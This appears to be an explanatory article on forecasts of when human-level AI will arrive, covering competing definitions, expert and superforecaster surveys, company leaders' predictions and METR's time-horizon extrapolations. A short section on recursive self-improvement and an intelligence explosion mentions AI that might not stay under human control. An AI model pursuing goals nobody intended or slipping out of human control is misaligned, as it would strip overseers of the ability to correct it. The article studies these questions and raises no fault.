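# How soon human-level AI could arrive, and whether the danger is concentrated near that point

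## What do "human-level AI" and "timeline" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work as well as people can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means nearly the same thing, and the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build it. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to well after 2050. Some of that spread exists because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but much of it exists because they use the same term for quite different machines.

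OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The word "most" leaves room for argument about which work counts and who decides. Other forecasters have tried to define the idea more precisely, and their definitions differ in the range of work they cover, the people a machine must outperform, and the price at which it must do so.

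### Four definitions

The broadest definition in common use comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 AI researchers gave forecasts for milestones including high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore work for which being human is itself a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. They were also asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do a job counts even if no employer uses it. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, and a machine that did a surgeon's work better but at twice the price would not meet the definition.

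Small changes in a question's wording can change the forecasts a great deal. The same series of surveys also asks when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question. In the latest round, the two 50% dates were 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, and the researchers who ran it could not fully explain the gap.

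A narrower definition leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote words the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecasts the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This makes the question easy to settle, but the panel could reach agreement some time after the system first exists.

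The two remaining definitions concern work inside a single AI company, and both come from a forecasting group. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as AI that can replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. The company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the best human researchers in what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman AI researcher as AI that the company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

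| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, physical work included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour |
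| Automated coder | All coding at one AI company | As productive as the company's human coders without AI | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research at one company, coding included | Equal to a staff in which every researcher has the taste of the best one | 1% of computing power for research taste, besides the 5% for coding |

The automated coder is the easiest of the four to reach. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so the coder cannot arrive later, and a machine that did every human task better and more cheaply could presumably write an AI company's code too. Coding is also easier to train for, because a computer can run code and check at once whether it does what it should, which gives a model a clear signal of success. For similar reasons, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers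 an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI research and development as a whole to be among the first kinds of work that machines take over.

However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether the automated coder has arrived. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. A company can reach that figure and still depend on engineers to decide what to build and join the pieces together.

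High-level machine intelligence is the hardest of the four to reach, if only because it includes physical work. The superhuman AI researcher and the expert panel's AGI have no fixed order, since a system could run an AI laboratory without being able to do a tax lawyer's work. A definition can also be strict in one respect and lax in another, a criticism that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes of the AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The question includes a robotics requirement, which a system that could already do remote jobs might not meet. But it includes no test of long, independent projects or original scientific insight, so a system might also satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs.

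### Uneven ability

People who are good at one kind of intellectual work tend to be at least passable at related kinds. AI systems' abilities are much less even. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working autonomously, have found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety than human experts had. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced human researchers can complete. These tasks are ordinary work for the researchers, though they take hours or days.

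AI also fails at physical tasks that people find simple, so how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Hastings-Woodhouse observed in October 2025 that language models could answer doctoral-level science questions while no robot could reliably assemble furniture. By 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already noticed that it is far easier to make a computer play draughts at expert level than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. His explanation was that seeing and moving evolved over a very long time and abstract reasoning over only a short time, so the older skills are more intricate and harder to copy.

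AI may not reach human level on a single date. A system may surpass the best human programmers in one year, the average manager some years later and the average plumber later still, and each of those dates counts as "human level" for some purposes. By the time its weakest skill reaches the human standard, most of its other skills will be far beyond it, so a machine that is only equal to a person at every skill may never exist. A system that cannot fold laundry may still be able to design its successor, so a remaining weakness is reassuring only if the feared outcome depends on the missing skill.

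### A timeline is a distribution

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. Forecasters usually summarise it by giving the probability of arrival by certain years, or the year by which the probability reaches a certain level. The most quoted number is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival.

A median date leaves out much of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2033, and a 25% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. Her median is 2033, but if she spreads the probability evenly over 2029 to 2033, she gives that year only a 5% chance. She thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2028 as it is to arrive after 2050 or never. These early and late cases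 should worry her most, but a colleague with the same median who gives 25% by 2031 and 75% by 2035 could reasonably ignore both.

The median can also move without her changing her mind. Suppose 2028 ends and no such system has appeared. That eliminates a quarter of her original probability, so she must scale up the other three quarters to total 100%. If she spreads the chance evenly between 2033 and 2050, her new median is 2042, nine years later than before, though she has learned only that AGI did not come early. In practice she would also have learned other things by then, which could easily outweigh this effect.

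Real timelines tend to be lopsided in the same way, because AI can arrive only a little sooner than expected but much later. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has since moved his forecasts earlier.

Most published timelines are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the AI Impacts survey were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. To produce an unconditional forecast, a forecaster must weight each case by its probability. Suppose she gives arrival by some date a 60% chance if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if governments or companies slow it,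 and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall figure is then 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Someone deciding whether to slow development needs the 60% and the 10% separately, because the 45% already includes a guess about that decision.

Survey results can also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's much-quoted median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

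### Measures of progress

To predict dates, forecasters need a measure they can track from one AI model to the next. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not the model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means the model could be expected to complete about four in five software tasks that take a skilled person that long.

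A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark can't distinguish strong models once they all score close to the maximum, but an index can still compare them because it links easier tests with harder ones.

Effective compute measures the inputs to training a model, not the model's abilities. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses for training, and effective compute multiplies that amount by the gains from better algorithms. A developer that uses three times the compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient has six times the effective compute.

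### From the human level to runaway progress

The idea that progress might accelerate out of control once machines reach the human level is older than any of these measures. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

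Good's machine is far above human level, but his argument relies only on its ability to design AI. A machine no better than the best human AI designers might therefore be enough to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. This is why the superhuman AI researcher, despite its narrow abilities, matters so much to people who worry about what comes next. If recursive self-improvement keeps speeding up progress, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which, according to Chan and colleagues, advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

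Good's condition that the machine be docile has since become the subject of a research field called alignment. Researchers in this field try to ensure that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, rather than goals nobody intended. Pistillo and colleagues judge that the leading companies do not yet have a clear method for doing this.

Some researchers conclude that most of the danger from AI falls in a short period around the arrival of human-level AI, here meaning a superhuman AI researcher. Machines would then begin to build their own successors. They think the yearly chance of catastrophe rises steeply as that point approaches, then falls if people survive it.

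## When do forecasters expect it, and why do they disagree?

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect human-level AI within about three years, each by his own definition. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect it around 2030. In surveys, AI researchers and other experts give dates in the 2040s or later.

### What each group expects

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time it has asked when it will be feasible to build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. The survey team produced these figures by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves.

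The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, brought the 50% date forward to 2042, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before any of the 2025 and 2026 models were released. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

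The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, but their median year is 2047.

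Without the condition, the experts' probabilities are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, each 80% of the conditional figure. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a 50% probability by about 2057.

The panel also forecasts what its members will say, which is easy to confuse with what will happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) found this mistake in the institute's report on an earlier question. Experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would describe progress up to 2030 as "rapid", and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" and still be sure that those panellists would be wrong. The institute has since corrected the wording.

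Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and about 1,800 people have answered its question on the first "weakly general" AI system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes this as a single system that can do what a typical college graduate does easily. The question's tests include solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The latest median is 3 September 2027, about ten months earlier than a previous median of 23 June 2028. For the first fully general system, which must also pass a robotics test, the latest median is 8 November 2030. The page for that question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, showed a median of June 2033 in late October 2025.

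Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has recently brought forward his forecast for AGI. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away, or 2028 to 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had given five to ten years in December 2025 and a date around 2030 in May 2026. Other outlets quote different earlier figures, as the Free Press Journal (2026) points out, so the size of the change is uncertain. Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

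Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines the goal by the kinds of work AI could do. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the field is already beginning to move past human-level AGI. These statements don't include probabilities, so a forecast of "two to three years" might mean even odds or near certainty.

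| Forecasters | When they answered | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
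| Metaculus users | 2026 | A weakly general system | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | A general system, robotics included | November 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | By early 2028 |

The dates for the researchers, the panel, the superforecasters and Metaculus are 50% dates.

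### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys ask some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, yet it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. In the latest round it was 56 years, with tasks forecast for 2042 and occupations for 2098, according to Portfolio.

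The researchers who ran the 2023 survey say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Second, the occupation question came after several others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about specific, difficult jobs may well give a later date than people who have only considered "every task" in the abstract.

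Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. Half of the respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance by certain years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports a similar gap in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for a year said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

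Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast, using the median opinion instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the occupation date, so the public has mostly heard the earlier of the two. Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

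Any survey date could therefore have come out decades earlier or later if the organisers had worded the question differently. The gap between 2042 in one survey and 2050 in another is almost no evidence that the two groups disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered only one wording of the AGI question, so nobody knows what another wording would have produced. Changes in the answers to an identically worded question are better evidence. Both the task date and the occupation date moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. But these changes can be erratic too. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date moved one year earlier and the occupation date moved 28 years later.

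### Why forecasters disagree

The most visible reason forecasters disagree is that they define AGI differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, but its answers are understandable under that definition, because a system can perform "a wide range" of tasks well and still do others badly. Researchers who said AGI already exists could still reject the claim that AI outperforms the best professionals in every office job.

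Two forecasts show how much of a disagreement can come from definitions. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a date of about 2057, roughly 23 years after Alexander's 50% date. The expert's date moves up to 2050 if AGI is assumed to arrive before 2100, which would narrow the gap to 16 years, but Alexander's forecast does not make that assumption.

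The 23-year gap may partly reflect different definitions. The panel's system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and convince most of the panel. Alexander gives no date for such a system, but he does forecast a stage later than his own AGI. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Adding ten years to 2034 gives roughly 2044, though medians do not add exactly. If the panel's system exists by the time AI does half of all knowledge work, Alexander's date for it is about 2044 or earlier, which leaves a gap of about 13 years or more. The difference in definition therefore accounts for at most about two-fifths of the original gap, and the rest is a disagreement about how AI will develop.

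Much of that disagreement comes from how far forecasters trust recent trends. Alexander relies partly on the growth of METR's time horizons, which he thinks would take AI past human performance near the early end of his range. He also gives some weight to the rule that predictions of dramatic change usually fail. This rule is based on a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Forecasters who give the base rate more weight get later dates from the same graphs. Deciding how much weight to give it is hard because there is no obvious set of earlier technologies to compare AI with. AI could belong with electricity and the computer, which took decades to change most workplaces, or with no earlier technology at all.

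Forecasters who extrapolate from trends must still choose which trend to use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or slow to the older rate. He often set his forecasts about halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued.

Access to unpublished models explains a smaller part of the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. People inside Anthropic could have known for some time that a model this strong existed. But such an advantage lasts for months, perhaps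 a year, so it cannot explain why one person gives 2028 and another 2057.

Company heads also have reasons to give early dates, since the promise of AGI helps them raise money and hire. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it still pushes his dates earlier. Sceptics can have interests too. Yann LeCun, who argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company developing a different approach. Such interests are a reason to check people's forecasts against what happened, which is now possible for many short-range forecasts.

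### Whose forecasts have held up

Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts by several groups with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

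The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

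Revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

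Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and several were his own. A long list of misses may also reflect a single mistake, because anyone who expected slower progress in general would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together. Over a longer period the record is more balanced. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier AI Impacts survey on 32 milestones and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that researchers in later rounds gave later dates for 15 of 18 milestones from the 2016 survey. The widespread underestimation Todd describes therefore seems specific to the recent period of fast progress and may not continue.

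Todd's finding about company leaders suggests a rough correction to their dates. If what they predict takes one to three times as long as they say, Hassabis's "two to three years" becomes two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But this rule is based on predictions about the next few months, and nobody has tested it on predictions about the next several years.

### Do benchmark forecasts say much about arrival dates?

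Nobody can yet score the forecasts of 2047 or 2050. Only the earliest predicted arrival dates have passed, and most were wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Hassabis still described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to The Decoder, Metaculus users once gave a median date of January 2026 for a weakly general system, and the question is still open. A median date should pass without the event about half the time, so one miss proves little. The question also requires a single system to pass every test, and a system might be able to do so before anyone demonstrates it. Still, these arrival dates were too early, even though most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores over the same period.

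People who expect human-level AI soon have done well at predicting benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's members, whose models give early dates, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in a contest to forecast AI progress during 2025. This makes their dates harder to dismiss as hype. But two of the three made their worst predictions on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Their early dates depend heavily on AI learning to do AI research, so an error on this benchmark matters more than an error on most others.

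The expert panel's own forecasts give the strongest reason for caution. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030 and, if AGI arrives before 2100, expects it in 2050. That leaves about 20 years between the benchmark and AGI. Suppose AI reaches the benchmark in 2028, halving the expected wait from 2026. If the experts were wrong only about the benchmark, the remaining 20 years stay the same and AGI arrives in 2048. If they were wrong about the pace of progress in general, the whole 24-year wait might also halve, and AGI would arrive in 2038.

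The record so far gives some support to each possibility. AI seems to have gone from solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, to producing new ideas within months, though Todd had thought it might still struggle with new ideas. This suggests that benchmark gains can carry over to real research. But mathematicians can check a proof without waiting to see its effects in the world, and most professional work can't be checked that way. AI has not had large effects on employment, which may be because the remaining obstacles lie outside the benchmarks, or only because employers are slow to adopt new tools. The panel's experts should probably move their AGI date earlier in light of the benchmark results, but how much earlier depends on what they think will take up those 20 years.

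## How are arrival dates calculated from trends?

To calculate an arrival date from a trend, a forecaster picks something measurable, estimates how fast it is growing and decides what level of it would amount to human-level AI. Forecasters can check the growth rate against each new AI model, but they can't check their choice of level until AI reaches it. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore still give very different dates.

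### The 2020 comparison with the brain

In 2020 the most detailed forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. She set out to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains that she treated computing power as the main obstacle, so she estimated when someone would be able to afford enough of it.

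Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, roughly 10^15 operations per second. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparable machine using the algorithms of 2020. One hypothesis was that training would take as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10^24 operations if growing up takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another was that training would have to match all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, which is vastly more. Between these extremes, the amount depended on how long the machine had to act on each example before it learned whether it had done well, which might be seconds for some skills and years for others.

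Cotra gave these hypotheses a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. From these projections, she calculated the probability that a developer could afford the training in each year. Her median date was about 2050.

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) includes a warning that it might contain errors. Its main weakness was how widely its hypotheses differed. Knowing how much a brain computes isn't enough to work out how much computation it takes to train one, and no AI system in 2020 was capable enough to show which hypothesis was closest to the truth.

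Once AI models could do useful work, researchers could measure that work directly. Cotra now works at METR and bases her forecasts on its time horizons. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

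### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which starts by measuring how long tasks take people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

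Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The curve is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. It can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, and it is always shorter than h.

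METR estimated that the Mythos preview has a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 3.1 hours. The curve through those two points gives a model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a 160-hour task. Someone who needs 80% reliability can give the model tasks only about a fifth as long as someone who accepts 50% can.

AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

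The people whom METR times are also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a freelancer or a new employee two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated 12 hours for that model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

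Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis also have large effects. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When it added the Mythos preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are hard to write. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. The longer a project lasts, the more likely it is to depend on colleagues, customers or decisions that nobody has made yet.

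Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the human timings, which it says come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If so, the horizons could all be wrong by a similar factor, but this would have little effect on the trend. If every task takes a person half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also half as long, and the horizon still doubles at the same rate.

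METR has since published results from a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the old set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

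### From 16 hours to a working year

A simple extrapolation starts with the Mythos preview, which had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year is about 2,000. The horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a month and seven times to reach a year, since 16 × 2^7 is 2,048.

| Time per doubling | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
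|---|---|---|
| 89 days | After 10 months, in January 2027 | After 20 months, in November 2027 |
| Four months | After 14 months, in May 2027 | After 28 months, in July 2028 |
| 207 days | After 23 months, in February 2028 | After 47 months, in February 2030 |

The fastest rate is METR's estimate for models released since 2024. The slowest is close to the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) found for the whole series since 2019. Using the slowest rate instead of the fastest delays the date when the trend reaches tasks that take a working year by more than two years.

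If GPT-6 Astra could do a 40-hour task in September 2026, the horizon had doubled 1.3 times in six months, or about once every four and a half months. This fits the middle row best, but the check is rough because METR changed its tasks in between and the figure for Mythos was a minimum.

The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, put growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. The post credits the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could increase their spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it becomes a large part. METR's figure of 3.6 months per doubling also works out at ten times a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

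Mistakes about the starting point matter less. If the true horizon in March 2026 was eight hours instead of 16, reaching a working year takes one more doubling, which adds three to seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a larger effect. The 80% horizon starts at 3.1 hours and must double 9.3 times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, it gets there in April 2029, nine months later than the 50% horizon.

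All these dates depend on the assumption that some finite time horizon amounts to human-level work. The exact length makes only a modest difference, since requiring ten years instead of one adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. But it is possible that no length is enough. METR (2026) warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An AI could complete a fully specified 2,000-hour programming task and still be unable to do an engineer's job if that job consists largely of working out what colleagues need. In that case, the horizon could keep doubling without ever giving a date for human-level AI.

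Other researchers think the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) describes the usual argument. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so each doubling should be easier than the one before.

Even a small effect of this kind changes the result greatly. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40 months. On this assumption, AI could do tasks of any length by July 2029, and nobody would need to decide which horizon counts as human level.

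A reader of Todd's post objected that people don't learn this way. A junior programmer who gets good at projects lasting several weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. The objection is serious because long projects may require skills that shorter ones don't.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when a leading company will have an automated coder, meaning an AI that the company would keep even if it had to give up its human software engineers. The model projects how fast the company's effective compute will grow as it buys chips and improves its algorithms, and estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The forecast arrival date is when the projected compute reaches that amount. Separate equations then describe how AI might speed up research further.

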